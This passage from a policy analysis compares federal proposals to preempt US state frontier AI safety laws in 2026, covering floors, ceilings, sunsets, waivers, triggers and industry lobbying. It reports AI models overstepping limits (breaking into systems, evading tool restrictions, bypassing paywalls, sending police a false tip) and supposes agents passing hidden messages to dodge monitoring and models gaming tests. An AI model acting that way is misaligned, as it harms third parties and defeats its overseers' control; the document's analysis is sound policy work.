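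The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. One example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which had no contract with the developer that would have protected it. The White House's request to protect developers from liability concerned crimes that other people commit with a model, so the draft would not directly contradict it. Congress could pass both rules, though courts might then have to decide whether a particular attack was a crime by the user or an unintended action by the model.

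Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in AI. Hashim calls this delay the draft's biggest problem. A floor reduces the harm because state laws would still apply in the meantime.

### The MONITOR Act and the limits of a floor

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verifiers to examine the models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three preempts stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

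An approval system could cause conflict preemption even in a bill meant as a floor if developers could not change approved safeguards without permission, as with generic drug labels. Congress could reduce this risk by expressly letting developers add safeguards on their own.

All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. A floor would also conflict with the White House's request for preemption, so it might face a veto.

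### Voluntary commitments

While Congress debated these bills, the administration made voluntary arrangements with developers. An executive order in June 2026 set up a system in which some developers could share new models with federal agencies before release, so the agencies could check for national security and cybersecurity risks. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

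Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, the White House task force on AI gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as having agreed to do so. These companies had also agreed to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

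These commitments could bring results sooner than legislation, because the companies will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins if they meet the deadline. But the accord is not a federal law, so it does not preempt any state law or add to the companies' binding duties. A company that broke its promise would not face a fine under the accord, though a government might sue it for deceiving the public.

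The distinction would matter most if Congress imposed a ceiling and treated the accord as a substitute for federal duties. Illinois could then no longer fine a developer for refusing an audit, and the developer could abandon the only remaining commitment.

### The proposals side by side

The table classifies each proposal by its effect on state frontier safety laws.

| Proposal | Design | State laws displaced and duration | Federal safety duties | Lawsuits | Status in early December 2026 |
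|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium, 2025 | Vacuum | Most AI laws; ten years, later cut to five | None | Exceptions of disputed effect | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Defense bill language, late 2025 | Bar on enforcing state AI laws | No final text | No final text | No final text | Left out of the bill |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No preemption by itself | None directly; federal agencies may challenge state laws | None | Federal suits against states | Directs federal agencies only |
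| White House framework, March 2026 | Vacuum for frontier safety | Laws on AI development and "undue burdens"; no end date | No frontier duties | Developers protected from penalties for other people's misuse | Request to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Ceiling | Laws on model development; three years | Frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Common-law claims preserved; auditors immune | Frontier sections became the FRONTIER Act |
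| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports; no end date | Three tiers of duties; emergency orders | Generally applicable laws preserved | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Ceiling | State AI laws; duration unclear | Duty of care; power to block models | Unclear | Not enacted |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Floor | Stronger state laws remain | Independent verification; power to block models | Unclear | Not enacted |
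| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Floor | Stronger state laws remain | Government testing and standards; power to block models | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Floor | Stronger state laws remain | Federal approval before release | Unclear | Introduced in the Senate |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No preemption | None | Voluntary commitments only | No change | Companies due to hire auditors by December 31 |

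## How safety duties keep up with new models under each design

Congress would write any of these bills with current models in mind, but developers would release several new generations while the law was in force. A duty that suits the models of 2026 might miss the main danger of a 2028 model, or require a test that no longer reveals anything. The law's design determines who could then change the duty and how soon.

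### Buzbee's argument for floors

A federal floor guards against too much risk, and a federal ceiling guards against too much regulation. In *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), law professor William Buzbee argues that they also differ in what happens after a regulator makes a mistake. He was writing just after federal legislators and regulators had embraced ceilings, previously rare, for risks ranging from new products to chemical plants.

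Buzbee starts from the premise that any regulator may choose badly. Its staff may know less than the companies they regulate, or may come to serve those companies' interests. Even a good rule can go out of date. His later paper, *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword*, applies this point to a proposed national cap on emissions. Legislators might set the cap too high to win votes, and even a cap that was right when it passed could prove wrong as the science developed.

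If a federal rule is too weak under a floor, a state legislature can require more, and a court can hold a company liable for carelessness that the rule allowed. Under a ceiling, only the federal government can correct the rule, which is why Buzbee prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice".

Federal officials often have reasons to leave a rule alone. Reviewing it takes work and may expose earlier errors, and companies that have paid to comply may resist a change. Courts can rarely order a federal agency to act unless a statute requires a specific step. Under a floor, people who fail to persuade the agency can ask a state to act instead. If several states adopt different rules, companies may ask Congress for a new national rule, as restaurants did with menu labels.

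The 15-year wait for stronger cigarette warnings fits this account. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reasons similarly about AI and recommends a strong federal floor that leaves states free to address new harms.

Buzbee accepts some ceilings and finds them easiest to justify for the design of a mass-produced product, because making different versions for different states would be expensive. A frontier model resembles such a product, since a developer generally offers the same one everywhere. But most frontier safety duties concern what the developer does, and a developer can send New York an extra report without building a second model.

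### Where the argument is weaker

A floor provides no backup when the federal rule is too strict. If Congress required a costly test that turned out to be useless, no state could excuse developers from it. Buzbee's case for floors therefore depends on weak federal rules being more common, more harmful or harder to correct than overly strict ones.

For catastrophic risks, there is some reason to think that making a rule too weak is a worse mistake than making it too strict. Mass casualties are irreversible, while a needless test wastes time and money. Companies also notice when a rule costs them too much and can hire lobbyists to fight it, but people left exposed by a weak rule may not know until something goes wrong. Buzbee cites research showing that industries have repeatedly overestimated what environmental rules would cost them. Still, a strict rule could delay useful models as well as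 dangerous ones, and the public would have trouble seeing what it had lost.

States make mistakes too. In *Preemption Choice*, a critical review of a book Buzbee edited, Greve points out that state officials and jurors can have distorted incentives, and that the combined demands of 51 or more regulators may be excessive. In *Against Preemption*, Hills (2007) describes a related argument that states tend to impose burdens on their neighbors.

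Buzbee answers that a mistake by one state does less harm than a national one, and that other governments can learn from it. This argument is stronger for local rules than for frontier AI. If New York required a harmful change to a model, the developer would probably make the same change for users in Ohio, and Ohio's voters could not vote out New York's legislators.

*Adaptive Federalism*, a law review article on environmental regulation, argues that a federal system needs both a variety of rules and a process for "winnowing and refining" them. A floor allows variety but does less to remove bad rules, which remain until the state repeals them, a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them. Bullock expects bad state laws to strengthen the case for preemption, and says Colorado's AI law did so before it took effect. He acknowledges that early rules can become entrenched, which is an argument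 for preempting them sooner.

Congress can let a federal agency revise a ceiling. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined a ceiling with rules written by the Commerce Department. Its lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said Congress must ensure that "our regulatory framework keeps pace", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An agency that watched the field closely could update a duty for the whole country at once, which no state can do.

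But the agency might act slowly, as the FDA did with menu labels, or weaken the rule, and under a ceiling no state could require more. Buzbee, in *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship*, warns that interest groups also press presidents and agencies for broader preemption. He cites a 2008 congressional staff report that the FDA's career staff had objected to its political appointees' preemption policies.

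Congress could reduce the risk of neglect by requiring the agency to review its rules every few years and answer petitions from the public, as Buzbee proposed for parts of the climate law. A fixed deadline would also give courts a specific duty to enforce.

Even a floor may leave states less room to regulate than it seems to. New York tried to restrict the sale of pollution permits to power plants in upwind states, whose sulfur dioxide caused acid rain. In 2003 the Second Circuit ruled that this interfered with the national permit market Congress had created, although the Clean Air Act has savings clauses that preserve stricter state rules. If Congress built an equally detailed system for frontier AI, a court might strike down a state rule for interfering with that system.

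### What happened in 2026

Governments had decades to work out who should regulate earlier technologies. Bullock describes how cities regulated electric power at first, when plants had to be within a few miles of their customers. States began to take over in 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale power under a federal agency in 1935. By contrast, ChatGPT had been public for less than three years when Bullock wrote in November 2025.

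On July 30, 2026, the same month as the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Poor containment contributed to that incident, so it reflects more than progress in capability. But both incidents show that models could by then break into systems their developers had not meant them to attack.

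A milder set of incidents is a better test of what reporting rules cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
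- using link-shortening services to evade limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that claimed it had seen someone who matched a description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

The state frontier laws would probably not require a developer to report any of this. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, so the triggers that depend on harm would not apply. The link-shortening comes closest to meeting the trigger for deceiving a developer, because Claude was evading a limit in its own tool. But it falls far short of showing a greater catastrophic risk. The laws' computing threshold may also exclude smaller models such as Haiku.

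Whether the law should cover such events is a harder question. If developers had to report every form a model wrongly submitted, officials might overlook the serious cases. But a pattern of small evasions could be an early warning of larger ones, and without a reporting requirement, officials would have to rely on developers to disclose it voluntarily, as Anthropic did. The legislators who wrote these definitions in 2025 had little experience to guide them, so they or others will need to revisit the question.

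The first responses to the October incidents did not require new legislation. IANS reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems and that Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing. Such steps can be much faster than passing a statute, but a company can reverse its own restrictions at any time.

### A hazard that appears in March 2028

Suppose a federal frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to test for a list of dangers and report certain incidents. In March 2028, researchers discover that AI agents from different companies have begun sending one another hidden instructions that help them avoid monitoring. Nobody has been hurt. The danger is not on the law's list, and the law's definition of an incident does not cover it.

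The table shows who could require developers to test for or report this hazard if Congress did not amend the law. It assumes that the floor and the two other ceilings give no federal agency power to add duties.

| Design | Who could add a duty | Earliest likely date | What could prevent or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Any state | September 2028 | No state acts, or states act slowly |
| Fixed ceiling | Nobody except Congress | None | Congress does nothing |
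| Ceiling with agency rulemaking | A federal agency | September 2028 | The agency is slow or unwilling |
| Ceiling with a three-year sunset | Any state, once the ceiling expires | January 2030 | Congress renews the ceiling |

Under the floor, New York's new frontier AI office could require reports by September 2028 if it took six months to write a regulation. A California law could follow in January 2029, since SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it. But New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 19 months after the legislature first passed it. At that pace, a bill passed in June 2028 would take effect in January 2030, no sooner than under the sunset.

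Under the fixed ceiling, states could not require tests or reports, however serious the hazard looked. A state attorney general might still be able to sue under general laws if Congress had preserved them, but that case would be much easier to win after someone had been harmed.

The ceiling with agency rulemaking has the widest range of outcomes. If the agency met the 180-day schedule that the July FRONTIER Act set for its main rules, developers would have a nationwide duty by September 2028, as soon as New York could act alone. The FDA took 44 months to turn its menu labeling proposal into a final rule. At that pace, developers wouldn't have the duty until November 2031, even if the agency published its proposal on the day researchers found the hazard. Emergency orders like those in the July bill could apply sooner, but only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be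 hard to prove from hidden messages alone.

Under the sunset, states would have to wait 22 months. The wait depends on when a hazard happens to appear. States would be powerless for almost three years if it appeared in February 2027, but for only a month if it appeared in December 2029.

The comparison changes if the federal rule is too strict. Suppose researchers instead show in March 2028 that a test the federal law requires has become useless, because models recognize it and behave differently. No state could waive the test under any of these designs. Only the agency with rulemaking power could drop it without an act of Congress. If New York had separately required the same test, developers under the floor could not stop running it until New York repealed its rule as well.

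Rulemaking power would therefore be valuable under a floor too. An agency could remove obsolete federal duties and add new ones nationwide, and states could still act if the agency failed to add them.

### Sunsets

A sunset returns authority to the states on a fixed date unless Congress renews the ceiling. The June 2026 draft had a three-year term. The policy analyst Dean Ball had earlier proposed the same term in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, but his federal duties would be permanent, so the ceiling would in effect become a floor after three years. If the federal duties expired along with the ceiling, developers would have only state law to follow.

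Buzbee favored a temporary ceiling for a national carbon market, which would give the new system time to develop. Even opponents would have a reason to make it work, because states might otherwise set up their own markets when the ceiling expired. Bullock suggests that a two-year ceiling might suit AI better than a three-year one. In the March 2028 example, the shorter ceiling would let states act from January 2029, ten months after researchers found the hazard.

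Congress has made such limits permanent at least twice. It replaced the temporary bar on state cigarette advertising rules with a permanent one in 1969. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, but Congress extended the bar repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that an industry can win a permanent ceiling in stages.

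States may also be unprepared when a ceiling expires. Massachusetts repealed its menu labeling rule after Congress acted, and a repealed rule does not automatically come back into force. Specialist staff may have left too. Congress could help by expressly allowing states to pass laws during the ceiling that would take effect when it ended.

### Waivers

A waiver lets a federal agency exempt a state from a ceiling. The best-known example concerns vehicle emissions. California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did, so when Congress barred state emission standards for new cars in 1967, it let California apply for waivers. Since 1977, other states have been able to copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards. Buzbee notes that California has used this power to develop useful policies, and that its failures have helped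 the country avoid larger failures.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant California a waiver unless it finds one of a few specified problems, such as that the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". It has granted dozens of waivers, but presidents have disagreed about greenhouse gases. California applied in December 2005 for a waiver to limit greenhouse gas emissions from cars. The EPA refused in 2008, then granted the waiver in 2009 under a new president. The agency withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022.

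In 2025 Congress canceled three California waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn recent agency rules without the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, and which bars the agency from later issuing a substantially similar rule. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that waivers were not rules under that act. California and ten other states sued the day President Trump signed the resolutions in June. However the courts rule on the procedure, the episode shows that a state can lose a waiver after one election, even if it has spent years building a policy on it.

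A similar system for frontier AI could let one state test a new duty and others copy it, so developers would face at most two sets of rules. But California waited three and a half years for its first greenhouse gas waiver for cars, which would be far too long for the hazard in the March 2028 example. Congress could set a short deadline and treat a request as approved if the agency misses it.

### Triggers

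A trigger delays preemption until the federal government takes a particular step. In the 1990 nutrition labeling law, that step was putting a federal rule into force.

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016 has two main triggers for preempting state restrictions. One is when the EPA publishes the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical. States then generally cannot adopt new restrictions on that chemical until the agency finishes the review or misses its deadline, which is three years after the review begins, or three and a half with an extension. States can continue to enforce existing restrictions.

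The other trigger comes later, when the EPA restricts the chemical or decides that it poses no unreasonable risk. Either decision generally preempts state restrictions covering the same risks and uses, apart from some older state laws. A finding of no unreasonable risk can therefore remove a state restriction without putting a federal one in its place.

In December 2019, the EPA designated 20 chemicals as high priority, and it published the scopes of their reviews in 2020. By mid-2023, the deadlines had passed and the reviews were still unfinished. States had generally been unable to add restrictions on those chemicals for more than two years. But the pause ended automatically at the deadline, which limited the damage by letting states act again. An industry that wanted a longer pause would have needed a new law from Congress.

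Congress could use a trigger to preempt state frontier AI rules one hazard at a time, as a federal rule on each hazard takes effect. In the March 2028 example, New York's rule on hidden instructions could apply from September 2028 until a federal rule replaced it, even if that took until November 2031. Developers would eventually have one national rule, and the public would have some protection in the meantime.

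A trigger can still fail if people disagree about whether federal action has met its conditions. Developers might argue that an existing federal rule on loss of control already covered hidden instructions, so New York could never regulate those instructions. An agency could also start a review just to stop states from acting, or adopt a weak rule to displace a stronger state rule. Congress could prevent the first tactic by letting states act during reviews, and the second by requiring the federal rule to be at least as strict as the state rules it replaces. California applies a similar test before it accepts a federal incident report in place of a state one.

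Someone would still have to decide whether state and federal rules conflicted. Buzbee proposed a committee of senior federal officials, perhaps with some state members, that would hear evidence about how the rules worked in practice before any court ruled. He modeled it on the committee that can grant exemptions from the Endangered Species Act. Congress never passed the climate legislation he designed it for, so the idea remains untested. Such a committee would make it harder for companies to claim a conflict without proof, but developers might have replaced the disputed model by the time the committee had held a hearing and a court had reviewed its decision.

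## Why developers seek a federal ceiling and what each design rewards

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI bills. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. The two requests can be consistent, because an industry that opposes regulation often has reasons to want a federal law once states start passing their own.

### How state laws create demand for a federal one

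In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, DeShazo and Freeman (2007) explain this change of position with what they call defensive preemption theory. They studied climate policy at a time when states were limiting greenhouse gas emissions and the federal government was not. Each new state law could raise companies' costs and make it harder to predict what the next state would require. Industries that had opposed federal regulation then asked Congress for a uniform rule that would preempt state laws.

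DeShazo and Freeman built on the work of Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who had noticed the same pattern in the first major federal air pollution laws. The car and soft coal industries sought uniform federal standards when they faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws.

State action also leads environmentalists to seek a federal law. They were dissatisfied with what states could achieve, since no state can do much about the climate on its own. DeShazo and Freeman use the term "regulatory sweet spot" for the situation in which both sides want a federal law for different reasons. They thought federal climate legislation would probably soon include a national market in emission permits, but Congress never passed such a law. The theory may therefore be better at explaining why both sides go to Congress than at predicting whether they will reach a deal.

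### What a weaker federal rule is worth

Suppose a developer offers the same model nationwide, and the strictest state's safety duties rate 6 on a scale of strictness. Congress is choosing between a federal rule rated 3 and one rated 5. Each additional point costs the developer the same amount.

| Design | Binding duty if the federal rule is 3 | Binding duty if the federal rule is 5 | Developer's saving from the weaker rule |
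|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Under the ceiling, the developer saves two units if it persuades Congress to choose 3 instead of 5. Under the floor it saves nothing, because it must meet the state's 6 either way. A developer therefore has more reason to weaken a bill that sets a ceiling than one that sets a floor. It would also prefer either ceiling to no federal law, since even the stronger one requires less than the state does.

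This incentive continues after the law passes. If a federal agency can revise the ceiling, the developer can keep pressing the agency to lower it from 5 to 3, and no state can require more. A vacuum would save the developer all six units, so it rewards companies for preventing any federal duty.

A floor does not remove the incentive for companies that state law barely covers. A start-up below the states' $500 million revenue threshold, for example, might have almost no state duties. It would have to meet whatever standard Congress chose for companies its size, so the weaker rule would save it two units under either a floor or a ceiling.

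### Lobbying in the states, and the value of certainty

Under a floor, a developer can still gain by persuading the strict state to weaken its law. If the state's rule is 6, repeal saves the developer three units when the federal rule is 3, but only one when the federal rule is 5. A developer that expects to win repeal therefore has some reason to want a weak federal floor.

A strict rule becomes harder for developers to loosen as more states adopt it. New York and Illinois both require incident reports within 72 hours, so a developer covered by both laws would have to get both changed to have a longer deadline. Cigarette makers preferred dealing with one state legislature to dealing with hundreds of town councils for much the same reason.

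A developer could also stop offering its models in the strict state. The federal rule might then be the one that binds it, and the difference between 3 and 5 would matter again. Leaving seems unlikely for frontier developers if the Illinois law's sponsors are roughly right that the three states with frontier laws have 40 percent of the country's AI market. But a threat to leave might still influence legislators.

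Companies also value uniformity for its own sake. Untereiner (2007) argued to the Senate Judiciary Committee that a single federal rule reduces the cost of doing business and helps small companies enter a market. Suppose that dealing with several state laws costs the developer two extra units in legal work and duplicate filings, for a total of 8. A federal ceiling of 7 would then save it one unit, even though its safety duties would be stricter than any state's.

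The developer would save more under a ceiling of 3, so it would still have an incentive to lobby for a weaker rule. But its support for a ceiling does not prove it wants weak duties. The duties it asks Congress to impose and its behavior toward state laws in the meantime are better evidence of what it wants.

The developer might also accept a ceiling of 8 if it expects the strictest state to move from 6 to 9 soon. This could explain why companies ask for preemption before state laws cost them anything.

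A large company may even benefit from a strict rule that costs its rivals more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. An annual audit would be a minor expense for either company but could be a serious one for a start-up.

### What developers have asked for

Axios (2025) reported that in early 2025 the leading AI companies shifted their message in Washington from "begging for regulation" to stressing growth and competition with China.

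OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI action plan are the clearest example. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), an opinion article by a lawyer who supports preemption, quotes OpenAI's request for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. In exchange, companies would share data with the federal government, but only voluntarily. With no binding duty on companies, this arrangement would be close to a regulatory vacuum.

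This is strong evidence for the theory, because it comes from the company's own submission. No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law, so OpenAI was trying to avoid future costs. The number of bills overstates those costs, since many bills never pass.

The timing of the industry's lobbying again fits the theory. By August 2025, five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI laws. OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

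Some investors took the same position but later offered more in return for preemption. Nathan Leamer ran a group that received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In late 2025, as a second preemption attempt was failing, he endorsed a federal framework that would have seemed too expansive six months earlier, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

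OpenAI's position in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the theory. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It also says in its public policy agenda that it supports state efforts to align around SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, even though the Illinois law requires annual audits.

On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, went further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, these would include:

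- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity requirements and clear rules on reporting incidents
- monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- evaluations of a model's alignment that developers must complete before deployment.

OpenAI also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before.

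Some of these duties go beyond the three state frontier laws, none of which requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before release. A duty to give notice when a model gets around security controls might also have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which may fall outside the state laws' definition of an incident. OpenAI would have no obvious reason to propose these duties if it wanted only the weakest possible federal rule.

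OpenAI may instead be accepting stricter duties in return for certainty. Lehane promised support for state legislation "until Congress acts". OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states create a national baseline that Congress later writes into federal law. If Congress made that baseline a ceiling, the federal law would displace the state laws it was modeled on.

OpenAI also had a reason to appear cooperative, because its own models had attacked another company in July and California's attorney general had opened an investigation in August. Stanciuc is skeptical of OpenAI's motives, observing that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) thinks OpenAI's federal and state positions are consistent because the company is trying to influence who writes the rules in both cases.

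Anthropic has funded the other side of the campaign over regulation. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose allied super PACs favor binding rules for frontier developers, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) But a company that favors regulation can still prefer a lighter version of it. Shakeel Hashim judged the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

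Defensive preemption therefore explains what developers asked for in 2025 better than what they asked for in 2026. Public statements are also easy to make, and a company may ask for less in private meetings. If a developer backed one of the floor bills from November, that would be stronger evidence against the theory, because the bill would not protect the developer from stricter state laws.

### What campaign money achieved in 2026

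AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such money. That total includes donors who disagree about regulation, such as OpenAI's president and Anthropic.

Gage divides the groups that spent money on candidates into three camps.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | General election results |
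|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law that preempts state ones | Lost its competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

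Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave another $25 million. These were personal donations, so they do not prove what OpenAI itself wanted. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First.

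AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage uses another tracker, with a total of $72.3 million, of which the industry side spent $27.9 million and its opponents, who wanted stronger rules, spent $44.4 million. That split does not fit a simple account of industry money against the public.

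The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. An expensive attack on the author of a state law might deter other state politicians from passing one, but the governor of Illinois still signed SB 315 a few weeks later.

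After the primaries, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Gage counts two other competitive races that Leading the Future entered and lost, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers South Carolina the only competitive one.

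By then Leading the Future was already struggling. It had started with about $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It ended the election with just over $20 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had acknowledged in October that AI money was failing to achieve its aims in politics.

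The safety groups' victories are weak evidence that their money worked better. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nine of the 10 candidates the third camp opposed were Republicans. The Public First network supported candidates from both parties, and its Democrats did much better, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. One of its winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will serve in Congress.

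Campaign spending is better evidence of what donors want. Leading the Future's donors spent tens of millions of dollars to elect candidates who might preempt state AI laws, so they evidently expected preemption to be valuable.

### What safety advocates could get for a ceiling

If developers value preemption, supporters of safety duties can ask for something in return. In the earlier example, the developer faced state duties of 6 and two units of extra cost from dealing with several states. Any ceiling between 6 and 8 would leave it better off while setting a stricter duty than any state's. A ceiling below 6 would weaken the developer's existing duty, and the developer would oppose a ceiling above 8.

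The room for a deal depends on how much the differences between state rules cost the developer. If New York, Illinois and California made their required filings nearly identical, the extra cost might fall from two units to half a unit, and the developer would then accept a ceiling of at most 6.5. Similar state rules make compliance easier but leave safety advocates with less to offer Congress and the industry.

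Advocates also have to guess what states would do without a federal law. If the strictest state would soon move from 6 to 9, a ceiling of 7 would be an improvement at first but a loss later. Developers might agree to that ceiling because they expect the state to act.

So far, the concessions attached to preemption proposals have grown. OpenAI offered only voluntary data sharing in March 2025, and Congress then twice declined to block state laws without a federal standard. In December 2025, Transformer predicted that the industry would have to "concede far more ground" in the next round. The ceilings proposed in the summer of 2026 came with published frameworks, incident reports and audits.

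Supporters of a federal ceiling could offer something other than a frontier safety duty in exchange for it. In June 2026 the White House and members of Congress discussed limiting state AI laws in exchange for support for a child online safety bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). They had not reached an agreement or written a text. Such a trade could help children, but if it displaced the state frontier laws, a child safety bill would not replace the incident reports or audits those laws require.

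The November elections strengthened the advocates' position. The morning after, Hashim predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill that was stronger than the July FRONTIER Act and had narrower preemption. He expected companies to soften their opposition to avoid upsetting the new Congress. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver.

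Even with 56 Senate seats, which Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They may also disagree among themselves, since *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) found little consensus on AI among the winners. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so developers' views could still be decisive if they influence the president.

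Safety advocates may have to accept a ceiling to get any federal law, because developers have much less reason to support a law that sets only a floor. In the example, a federal floor of 5 would change nothing for a national developer, and a floor of 7 would add one unit to its burden. The restaurant industry backed national menu labels only when they came with a ceiling, and the FRONTIER Act lost its main Republican sponsor when it became a floor.

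But accepting a ceiling is risky for advocates, because developers could escape state law before the federal duties took effect, as restaurant chains did with menu labels. Developers would then have less reason to help the federal system succeed. Even if Congress delayed preemption until the duties applied, a later Congress or agency could weaken those duties.

Advocates can also refuse a bad deal, because the state laws remain in force if Congress does nothing. This gives them more bargaining power than health groups had in states with no smoking rules. When a developer offers one model nationwide, a strict duty in one state can already protect people elsewhere, so a weak federal ceiling could be worse than no federal law.

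Congress could make a floor more attractive to developers by letting one federal filing satisfy every state that required the same information. In the example, ending the duplicate work would save the developer two units, so the developer would still gain one unit under a floor of 7. The state frontier laws already allow this for some federal rules. But a single filing would not protect developers from stricter state laws in the future, and they may want that protection most.

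## The case for one national rule and the limits of the public health comparison

Developers can be right that the country needs a federal ceiling even if they want one for selfish reasons. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) made the fullest early argument for a national rule on AI models in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, written while California was considering SB 1047. They would let states regulate how people use AI, in hiring for example, but not the models themselves.

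The case for one national rule rests on four premises: a model is one product sold everywhere, state duties may conflict, federal agencies know things that states don't, and national security is a federal task.

### One product, sold everywhere

A developer spends huge sums on a model and recovers them by selling it online to as many customers as possible. Because it generally sells the same model everywhere, one state's restrictions can govern the whole country. Ball and Rozenshtein consider this the most fundamental problem with state regulation. Most leading developers are in California, where most Americans cannot vote. Californians might be more willing than other Americans to accept slower progress in return for a lower risk of disaster.

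In a 1967 report, a House committee raised the same concern about cars. It warned that carmakers might build every car to the strictest state's standard, so that drivers nationwide would pay more while only one region benefited (Glicksman and Levy, 2007, *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*).

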